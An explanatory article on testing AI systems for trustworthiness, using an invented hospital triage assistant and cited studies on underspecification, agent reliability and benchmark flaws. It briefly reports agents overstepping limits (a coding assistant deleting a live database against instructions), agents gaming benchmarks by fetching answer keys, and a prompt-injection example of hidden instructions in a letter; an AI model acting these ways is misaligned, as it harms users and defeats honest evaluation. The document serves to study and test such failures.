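# Testing AI Systems for Trustworthiness: Performance, Fairness, Robustness, Safety, Security and Explainability

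## What trustworthiness means and what each test area covers

Trustworthiness testing means gathering evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will meet the expectations of the people it affects. Standards bodies and researchers have listed the properties to test, and their lists largely overlap but define the categories differently. One workable division has six test areas. Performance tests check whether the system's answers are correct, which is the most familiar kind of evidence. Fairness tests check whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups of people, and robustness tests check whether its results hold when conditions change. Safety tests measure how much harm it causes, security tests check whether an attacker can make it fail, and explainability tests check whether the reasons it gives are the real ones.

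An invented hospital assistant can illustrate all six test areas. It is built on a large language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text) and reads patients' messages and any attached letters. It marks each message urgent or routine, writes a short reason, and can book appointments. Because it can book appointments, it is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps rather than only answering. Any figures given for the assistant are also invented.

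### How a trained model differs from a program

A conventional program carries out instructions that its developers wrote. A hospital could use one to sort messages, with a rule that marks a message urgent if it contains the words "chest pain". Anyone who can read the code can predict what the program will do with a given message, and a tester can trace a fault to a line of code.

Nobody writes such rules for a trained model. Developers collect examples, such as old messages that nurses have already sorted, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the nurses' decisions closely enough. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), the course text for an international testing certificate, describes how this changes a tester's job. A model can have billions of these internal numbers, called parameters, so inspecting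 them explains very little. Much of the specification exists only implicitly, in the training data, and the same input may not produce the same output twice.

ISO and IEC, which jointly write international standards for information technology, explain in a draft of their AI quality standard that developers expect a certain error rate from AI systems, so both correct and incorrect outputs need careful measurement (ISO/IEC, 2022). The published standard repeats an earlier conclusion that conventional software testing may not always be able to measure whether an AI system achieves its planned result (ISO/IEC, 2023). Testers therefore estimate how often a model is right, and they can learn almost nothing about that rate from a single photograph of a cat labelled "dog".

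### The vocabulary of a test

Developers estimate the rate on a held-out test set, which is a collection of labelled examples drawn from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. They often use one part of their data to train the model, a second to compare and tune versions of it, and a third to test the final version. The third part has to stay unused until the end, because a model tuned on certain examples will score better on those examples than on new ones. Results also apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues treat an updated model as a new system that needs to be tested again.

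A test oracle is the source a tester uses to determine the correct output. It can be a label, a rule, an expert or another model, and if it is poor, every result that depends on it is unreliable. For a calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. For the hospital assistant, it might be a panel of nurses, but two experienced nurses can disagree about whether a three-day headache is urgent. A second AI model could grade the assistant's written reasons far faster than any panel, but Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn that such a grader may reproduce the biases and errors of the system under test.

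Accuracy measures the share of all outputs that are correct. Sensitivity measures the share of truly urgent cases that the system catches, and for a hospital it is usually the more important of the two. An acceptance threshold is the value a measure must reach for the system to pass. The syllabus gives examples such as 95% accuracy for an image recogniser, 90% sensitivity for a system that predicts defects, and half a second to stop a production line once someone has triggered a shutdown. No formula supplies these thresholds, so a hospital has to decide for itself how many missed urgent messages it can accept.

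Finally, a measured value carries uncertainty because the test set is a sample. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a measured result, given the size of the test. For a share p measured on n independent examples, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 90 of 100 test messages right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 84% to 96%. If it gets 900 of 1,000 right, the measured accuracy is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%. With an acceptance threshold of 85%, the larger test supports a pass, while the smaller one is inconclusive. The "95%" means that over many repeated tests, about 95% of the intervals produced this way would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance in which messages were sampled. If the labels are wrong, or the test messages do not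 resemble the ones patients really send, a large test gives a narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Trustworthiness as something a tester can check

Trustworthiness is a system's ability to meet the expectations of those affected by it in a way that can be verified. This wording is close to a definition that *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) takes from a draft international standard. Those affected have different expectations. In a hospital, a patient wants a prompt answer, a nurse wants few false alarms, and the lawyers want records. Under this definition, a system that works well is still not trustworthy if its owner can show no evidence that it does.

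Trust is different from trustworthiness. Patients may trust an assistant that misses half of their urgent messages, or distrust one that misses almost none. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making*, a 2024 review of how people use language models when making decisions, treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a quality of the thing that someone trusts. A user survey measures trust, while testing the system assesses its trustworthiness.

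Mattioli and colleagues point out that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense. Such measurement compares a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, and trustworthiness has no such reference. Its separate attributes can be rated on scales, although some, such as how easily a person can interpret an output, depend on human judgment. For this practical reason, testing is divided into areas, each with its own test inputs, procedure, measures and pass criteria.

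### The six test areas

Performance means functional correctness, or how often the system gives the right output for its task under ordinary conditions. Testers usually measure this on a random sample of the cases the system will meet. For the hospital assistant, a typical measure is the share of urgent messages that it marks as urgent.

Fairness testing breaks the same kind of result down by group to find out whether errors affect some people more than others. For example, it can check whether the assistant misses urgent messages more often when patients write in a second language. A system with balanced results can still be unfair. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across groups but which people with disabilities cannot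 use.

Robustness tests check whether results hold when conditions change, for example whether the assistant still marks a message urgent when the attached letter is a poor photograph. Some changes are small, like a misspelt drug name or a crooked scan. Others are a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a hospital opens a children's ward and the assistant starts receiving messages from parents.

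Safety concerns how often a system causes harm in ordinary use and how severe that harm is. By the definition NIST adopts, a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions. A tester might ask how often the assistant books a patient with stroke symptoms into a routine appointment, and how the delay would affect that patient.

Security testing covers deliberate attacks. An attacker may want the system to fail, leak private data or take an action its owner never intended. For example, testers might check whether an instruction hidden in an attached letter can make the assistant cancel other patients' appointments.

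Explainability testing measures whether an explanation is faithful, meaning how accurately it reflects what determined the output. If the assistant writes that it marked a message urgent because of chest pain, testers check whether it would have done so without the chest pain, simply because the patient wrote in capital letters.

### How the main lists divide the ground

NIST's 2023 framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, fair (its makers keep harmful bias under control), secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and accountable and transparent. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others and notes that the characteristics can conflict. The framework is being revised, and in December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence),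 for public comment. The 2023 characteristics remain in use in the meantime, and NIST is basing a profile for critical infrastructure on them.

ISO/IEC 25059 extends a general software quality model to AI, so it also covers matters such as compatibility and ease of maintenance that few people would associate with trust. ISO/IEC published the first edition in June 2023. The second edition, which ISO lists as its replacement, is still a draft, and voting on it closed on 12 March 2026. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, an online overview of the standard, already refers to a final draft, while CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version, has a planned publication date of July 2027. The second edition adds a quality model for AI services and an entry for environmental sustainability. A separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing methods.

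TrustLLM is a research benchmark for large language models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists its eight dimensions as safety, truthfulness, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review of the field, the benchmark tests only six of them, with more than 30 datasets and 16 models.

The table compares the three lists with the six test areas, with three further properties at the bottom. The ISO/IEC column follows the draft second edition.

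| Property | NIST | ISO/IEC 25059 | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Valid and reliable (accuracy) | Functional correctness | Truthfulness |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Part of societal and ethical risk mitigation | Fairness |
| Robustness | Valid and reliable (robustness) | Robustness, under reliability | Robustness |
| Safety | Safe | Safety | Safety |
| Security | Secure and resilient | Security, but adversarial inputs under robustness | No entry; some attacks under safety |
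| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Part of societal and ethical risk mitigation | No entry; transparency is nearest |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Confidentiality, under security; also societal and ethical risk mitigation | Privacy |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency, under interaction capability | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability, under security; also societal and ethical risk mitigation | Accountability |

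The same word can mean different things in different lists. "Performance efficiency" in ISO/IEC 25059 covers speed and resource use, whereas performance as a test area covers correct outputs. Truthfulness in TrustLLM means representing information, facts and results accurately. This is narrower than functional correctness, which also covers actions such as booking the right appointment. Machine ethics, which includes a model's agreement with general human ethical standards, has no separate row; it falls under safety where it can be tested as harm, and under fairness where it can be tested as unequal treatment. Other research lists divide the areas differently, and *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) finds no unified terminology for measuring the trustworthiness of language models.

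Privacy, transparency and accountability also need a place among the six test areas. A privacy failure falls under security if an attacker extracts a patient's record, and under safety if the assistant puts one patient's diagnosis into another patient's reply with no attacker involved. Questions of consent, such as whether the hospital may use old messages for training at all, need a legal review because testing the model can't answer them.

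Transparency is mostly about disclosure. CEN defines it as the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders, which a reviewer can check by reading the documentation. NIST distinguishes transparency, which covers what happened in the system, from explainability, which covers how the system reached a decision. Checking whether a stated reason is the real one requires experiments and falls under explainability. Accountability belongs to people and organisations, so the assistant itself cannot pass or fail a test of it. Somebody at the hospital has to answer for a missed stroke, and test records are evidence in that process.

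### Where the borders run

Each of the three lists puts deliberate attacks in a different category. NIST names adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) among common security concerns, along with the poisoning of training data and the theft of models. ISO/IEC count adversarial inputs under robustness, with unseen, biased and invalid inputs. TrustLLM tests jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) under safety. Like ISO/IEC, the research taxonomy that *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* reproduces puts adversarial attacks under robustness, together with distribution shift.

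In the six-part scheme, robustness covers accidental disturbance and security covers deliberate attack. The two could reasonably be grouped together, since a deliberately altered letter is just another unusual input to the model, and developers can use adversarial examples in training to make it sturdier. For a tester, however, they are very different. A faulty scanner smudges letters at random, while an attacker looks for the most damaging change and tries a new one after each failure. An assistant that handles 99% of random smudges correctly may still fail every time against someone who has found the remaining 1%.

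Safety and security differ in a similar way. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues distinguish the two in their account of red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Red teaming for security tends to concentrate on malicious inputs, while red teaming for safety often looks for harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as unsafe medical advice to a user with no harmful intent. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also distinguish safe behaviour from the protection of a system against malicious interference in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that revise themselves.

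A failure's test area depends on its cause, even when the harm is the same. Overlooking a heart attack is a safety failure if the assistant missed it because the patient described it vaguely, but a security failure if a letter contained a hidden instruction to mark everything routine. A patient inventing symptoms to get an earlier appointment is a less obvious case, but it also belongs under security because the deception is deliberate.

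Performance overlaps with both safety and robustness. A missed urgent message is one error among others in a performance test, but safety testing also considers the harm it could do to the patient, so the message may properly appear in both sets of results. The boundary between performance and robustness depends on what "ordinary conditions" means. Real patients misspell words, so a fair random sample of their messages will contain misspellings, and handling these is part of performance. Robustness testing begins when the tester goes beyond that sample, by adding misspellings on purpose or collecting the worst scans in the archive. A test that uses inputs chosen to probe one specific behaviour in this way is called a stress test. The hospital has to write down which messages count as ordinary before testing starts, or two testers will record the same failure under different test areas.

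## Why checking for correct outputs is not enough

The simplest way to test the hospital assistant would be to collect a thousand old messages, compare its answers with the nurses' answers, and approve it if enough match. This tests functional correctness, and an assistant that fails should go back to its developers. We learn much less from a pass, because the score covers only messages like the ones in the test, and several models can get the same score while behaving differently on other messages. The score also gives minor and serious mistakes equal weight, and it depends on somebody knowing the right answers.

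### A score describes only inputs like those in the test

If testers draw a held-out test set at random, the model's score is a fair estimate of its average performance on future data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this as a kind of contract in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The contract doesn't cover other data, such as messages from parents after a hospital opens a children's ward.

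Testing can also miss a shortcut when the test data come from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Held-out images from the same source contain the same marks, so relying on the marks raises the model's score. In a clinic, the model would have to judge lesions before any doctor had marked them, so it would not have this clue.

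### Models with the same score can behave differently elsewhere

The ink marks are a fault in the data, and any model trained on those images would tend to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues focused mainly on a less visible problem they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. It then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the developer can't tell from the held-out score which kind it is.

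D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass the disease on and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does β = 0.8 with D = 2. Both fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 40% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 8%. When they fitted such a model from different starting values, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

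The epidemic model has two adjustable numbers, but a neural network has millions. To see how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting values. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and artificially damaged versions of them.

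| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The fall from 75.9% to 19.7% shows that scores on ordinary photographs do not carry over to pixelated ones. The last column shows underspecification. The 50 models scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones were spread 24 times as widely. The two scores were barely correlated, so a developer who chose the model with the best score on ordinary photographs would have been choosing almost at random for pixelated ones.

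A larger model, trained on far more images, scored higher on both ordinary photographs (86.2%) and pixelated ones (55.5%). Its copies' scores still differed, and on images with changed contrast they differed more than those of ResNet-50's copies. The two kinds of score are sometimes related. Copies of the larger model that scored better on ordinary photographs also tended to score better on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings (a rank correlation of 0.47).

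D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in medical systems, though the evidence is weaker. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting values. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the larger differences were unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

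The skin-type result is weaker. Ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions, all produced by the same procedure, varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, so a tester might have judged one version fairer than another. For three of the four skin types the researchers checked, chance could easily explain the variation. The fourth stood out (p = 0.03), but one such result among four comparisons is not very surprising. The researchers call the result exploratory.

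Language models showed the effect too. The team trained 100 versions of a model called BERT to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The team also measured how closely each version's associations between gender and profession followed US employment figures. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others with nearly the same accuracy.

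More data from the same source may not solve this problem. If every bird in the training photographs sits among trees, the data do not show whether the label "bird" refers to the animal or the background. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call this missing information the underspecification gap. They conclude that without further assumptions an ordinary score cannot identify the model that will work best on different data, although they acknowledge that other researchers have suggested it can. Someone who knows the task has to supply the missing information, for instance by adding photographs of birds in city streets.

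Stress tests can supply it. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, all of which the hospital could use. It could compare results for different groups of patients within the ordinary test set. It could run the assistant on data that differ in a known way, such as letters from a new scanner. It could also change one detail of a message, such as the patient's sex, and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. Few hospitals will train 50 copies of a model, but their suppliers retrain models regularly, so retests of an updated version must include the stress tests even if the ordinary score has not changed.

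### What an average leaves out

Even on ordinary messages, a single score gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two versions of the hospital assistant each get 950 of 1,000 messages right, so both score 95%. The first makes 50 mistakes by marking routine messages urgent, which takes up some of the nurses' time. The second misses 50 urgent messages, 40 of them from patients writing in a second language. A hospital would not consider the two versions equally good.

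It also matters whether people can predict the mistakes. If a hospital's assistant always fails on messages about medication, the hospital can send those messages to a nurse. It wouldn't know which messages to send if the failures followed no pattern.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure differences of this kind in agents. They did so partly in response to incidents such as one where Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries and broke them down into twelve metrics.

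| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users word a request differently |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
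| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under the airline's rules. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, which left variation from sources such as server load.

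In further runs they reworded the requests, changed data formats and injected faults into about a fifth of the tool calls. They also asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task, and used another language model to look for broken rules.

Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. If a customer is entitled to a refund and the agent approves it in three of five identical runs and refuses it in the other two, p is 0.6 and the task scores (0.2)² = 0.04. Four approvals would score 0.36 and five would score 1. Five refusals would also score 1, because an agent that is wrong every time is perfectly consistent.

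The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

Consistency distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04. A developer can find and fix the first agent's weaknesses, but the second agent may fail any task on any run.

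An agent can score well for outcome consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research team's public record of its results, the least accurate of the 15 agents scores 0.80, mostly for this reason, although it succeeds only 16.7% of the time. Using only five runs per task can also inflate the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. The team's first published version used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task without five identical results, so its consistency figures cannot be compared with the corrected ones.

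### What improved and what hardly did

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months the study covers, while consistency hardly improved. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows that, on GAIA, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.2% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but overall consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* listing, an agent with 34.7% accuracy and another with 71.5% both have an outcome consistency of 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

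Calibration and safety improved noticeably in recent models, which estimated their own success more realistically and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents also handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but several still had trouble with reworded requests.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. This matters when an agent's confidence is used to decide which cases a person should check. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every message is well calibrated, but the nurses can't use that confidence to tell which messages to check.

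The researchers combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, leaving out safety so that averaging does not hide rare disasters. They report that this score rose only slightly. Comparing it with accuracy is a little unfair, because the two scores have different amounts of room to improve. Every agent on the tracker already scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little to gain. Consistency scores range from 0.69 to 0.84, which leaves more room to improve, so the slow progress on consistency is the more convincing result.

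The study's two benchmarks cover only a narrow sample of what agents do, and its τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks. The study ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might have produced different results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Turning off deliberate randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The study did not cover deliberate attacks, fairness or explanations. It also predates newer models, including Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether they are more consistent.

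### When nobody can say what the right answer is

Accuracy, sensitivity and the outcome consistency measure from Rabanser and colleagues all require someone to mark each result right or wrong. This can be difficult, which is known as the test oracle problem, and Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give several causes. Developers may start with vague or missing requirements, so no document defines the expected result. Some tasks are too complex for a person to check, and judging the results of others is a matter of taste. The correct behaviour of a system that keeps learning after release may also change.

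All but the last of these can affect the hospital assistant, even if it never learns from new messages. Nurses can usually agree on whether a message is urgent. But the reason the assistant gives has no single correct wording, and a doctor could need an hour to judge its summary of a long medical history.

A poor oracle can distort results badly. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the cleaned one. Some of that gap may arise because the remaining tasks are easier. But the agents' confidence also matched their results better on the cleaned set, as one would expect if the faulty key had caused confident, correct answers to be marked wrong.

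Even with a correct answer key, an agent can get credit for an answer it didn't work out. The Princeton team discovered that its agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file stored alongside the questions and on public websites that host copies of the benchmark. In many cases, an agent went straight to one of those copies. The team has since closed these routes. It found them by examining how the agents worked, because the outputs alone would have looked correct.

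Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list several partial solutions for testing a system when the correct output is hard to determine. Testers can consult experts or a second model, or agree on limits instead of exact answers, such as a self-driving car's maximum stopping distance. They can also compare two versions of a system, or check that related inputs produce suitably related outputs, even if they don't know the right answer for any of those inputs.

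Repeated runs can expose some mistakes without an answer key. If the hospital assistant reads the same message five times and marks it urgent three times and routine twice, at least two of those answers are wrong, whichever label is correct. But five identical answers may also all be wrong.

### The argument that a capable enough system needs no separate tests

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current AI systems need more than accuracy testing because they are far from perfect, and two systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are replying to the objection that the extra testing will become unnecessary as systems improve. They accept that a system that is always right is also consistent and makes no more mistakes for one group of patients than for another.

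Their own data partly support the objection. The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the larger image model handled pixelated pictures much better than the smaller one. Capability helps, and a hospital choosing between two assistants could reasonably begin with the more accurate one.

The hospital still needs the other tests. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9%. An assistant sorting messages would not necessarily fail as often, because benchmark makers look for hard tasks. But even an assistant with 99.5% accuracy would make 1,000 mistakes a year if the hospital received, say, 200,000 messages. The hospital would need to examine those mistakes, because they could be harmless and evenly spread, or they could be missed heart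 attacks concentrated among patients who write in a second language.

The objection also depends on a kind of accuracy that a held-out test cannot measure. The other tests would be redundant only if the system were right on every input it will ever receive, including damaged letters, unfamiliar patients and messages written by attackers. A perfect score on a thousand ordinary messages is not evidence of that, and collecting the evidence would require running those other tests. Explanations would need their own test even then, because an assistant could sort every message correctly and still give the nurses a false reason for its decision.

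## Performance: how often and how well the system does its task

The arithmetic of a performance test is easy. Most ways to get a wrong result come earlier, when the hospital chooses the test messages and decides on the right answers.

### From sample to verdict

In the process Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe, stakeholders agree on the system's purpose and its acceptance criteria (the scores it must reach) before anyone builds the model. If a hospital chooses the passing score after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that the assistant meets.

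Suppose the hospital settles on 90% sensitivity and draws 2,000 messages at random from the past three months. Staff picking messages by hand would probably leave out the muddled ones, which are the hard ones. Two nurses label each message independently, without seeing the assistant's answer, and a senior nurse settles their disagreements. The hospital should also record how often the two nurses agreed. If they agreed on only 90% of messages, the difference between an assistant that scores 94% and one that scores 96% means little.

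A small clinic may not have 2,000 messages to spare. Its developers can use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, check on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for checking. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues still advise setting aside a small untouched test set, because the average score from cross-validation is too optimistic when developers have also used it to choose the model's settings.

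Speed and cost need to be tested separately from accuracy. An assistant that answers in one second may be no better at sorting than one that takes a minute, so the hospital should also set a limit for waiting time. For agents, though, the time and money allowed affect the score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of hacking skill in which agents kept improving as they processed more text, up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An agent's score therefore means little unless the tester also states how much time and money the agent could use.

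### Four measures from one table

The assistant's results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Nurses: urgent | Nurses: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: urgent | 184 | 90 | 274 |
| Assistant: routine | 16 | 1,710 | 1,726 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Testers usually calculate four measures from such a table.

| Measure | Meaning | Result | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
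| Accuracy | Share of all messages sorted correctly | 1,894 of 2,000 = 94.7% | Urgent messages are rare |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of urgent messages caught | 184 of 200 = 92% | The assistant marks nearly everything urgent |
| Specificity | Share of routine messages left as routine | 1,710 of 1,800 = 95% | Routine messages are so common that a small error rate produces many false alarms |
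| Precision | Share of urgent flags that are right | 184 of 274 = 67% | The share of urgent messages changes |

A program that marked every message routine would score 90% accuracy, close to the system's 94.7%, while missing all 200 urgent messages. Agent benchmarks have the same weakness. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Testers should work out what a useless system would score and report that number next to the real one.

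Nurses can use precision to judge how likely a flagged message is to be urgent; here, the chance is two in three. Precision measured at one hospital may not hold at another, because it depends on the share of messages that are urgent. If only 2% of a clinic's messages were urgent, 2,000 messages would include 40 urgent ones. The same assistant, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would catch about 37 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 27%.

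Some testers combine precision and sensitivity into one number, the F1-score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The assistant's F1-score is 78%. The score gives precision and sensitivity equal weight, although few hospitals would consider them equally important.

### Whether 92% meets a 90% threshold

The sensitivity of 92% comes from only 200 messages, because the 1,800 routine ones say nothing about it. The simple formula for a confidence interval gives about 88% to 96%, but it becomes less dependable as a share approaches 0% or 100%. A better choice is the Wilson interval:

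(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.92, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 87% to 95%. It includes values below 90%, so the hospital has not yet shown that the assistant meets the threshold. An assistant whose true sensitivity was exactly 90% would catch at least 184 of 200 urgent messages in about one such test in five.

For the whole interval to be above 90%, the assistant would have had to catch 189 of the 200 urgent messages. Catching 92% again would also be enough in a larger test with about 865 urgent messages. If one message in ten is urgent, that test would require drawing and labelling about 8,650 messages. The hospital should fix the new number in advance, because testers who keep adding messages until the whole interval is above 90% will pass too many assistants whose true catch rate is 90% or lower.

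### Scores and calibration

Many systems give a score as well as a verdict, and users choose the cut-off above which the system raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more urgent cases but produces more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

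A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to US hospitals, provides a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model's second version on 198,494 hospital visits without showing staff the results. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it. At the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82.4% of cases, but only 11.4% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis.

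To check calibration, testers group cases by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of its cases that turned out positive. If the hospital assistant gives 100 messages an 80% chance of being urgent and only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in that range. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

That average can mislead when the condition is rare. Using the same definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.05, or five percentage points, which is larger than the share of visits that involved sepsis (2.9%). A model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have had an error close to zero but would have been useless. Staff can also mistake a raw score for a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk.

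### Written answers and agents

Nurses might grade the assistant's written reasons by giving 2 points to one that names the decisive symptom and adds nothing false, 1 to a vague one and 0 to a wrong one. The hospital would do better to set a limit on the share of zeros than to use the average grade, because ten dangerous reasons among a thousand good ones would barely lower the average.

Testers commonly check an agent's actions by comparing the final state of a database with the expected state. This works only if the tester has thought of every acceptable result. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, audited τ-bench's airline tasks and found one that accepted three changes to a booking in only one order, although the airline's policy allowed others. They replaced that order with a list of valid orders.

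A model used to judge another model's work needs its own performance test. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the records of failed τ-bench runs and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They then compared the models' verdicts with those of the research team, which blamed the benchmark in 25 of the 50 airline tasks.

| Judge | Tasks blamed on the benchmark | Of these, confirmed by people | Agreement with people |
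|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 80% |

Agreement of 72% is not very impressive, since tossing a coin would give about 50% here. Claude's 80% is close to the 82% agreement between the research team and the separate audit by Cuadron and colleagues. Most of both judges' mistakes were sound tasks that they marked as faulty, and they missed very few faulty ones. The figures may be slightly too high because the team started from a list that the models had helped to produce. Newer models may judge better, but a hospital would have to confirm that on its own messages.

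Changing the model that judges the answers can change the score, even if the system under test stays the same. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, therefore asks testers to report the judge model and the company that supplied it.

Agents also vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task and have to say how they count the repeats. The average success rate estimates the share of requests that will succeed. A stricter measure counts only the tasks that an agent completes every time. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and its failures are independent, it has only a 59% chance of completing a given task in all five of five runs. Repeats don't replace new cases. Five runs on each of 200 messages produce 1,000 results from only 200 different cases, so a confidence interval that treats the results as independent will be too narrow.

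### Wrong labels

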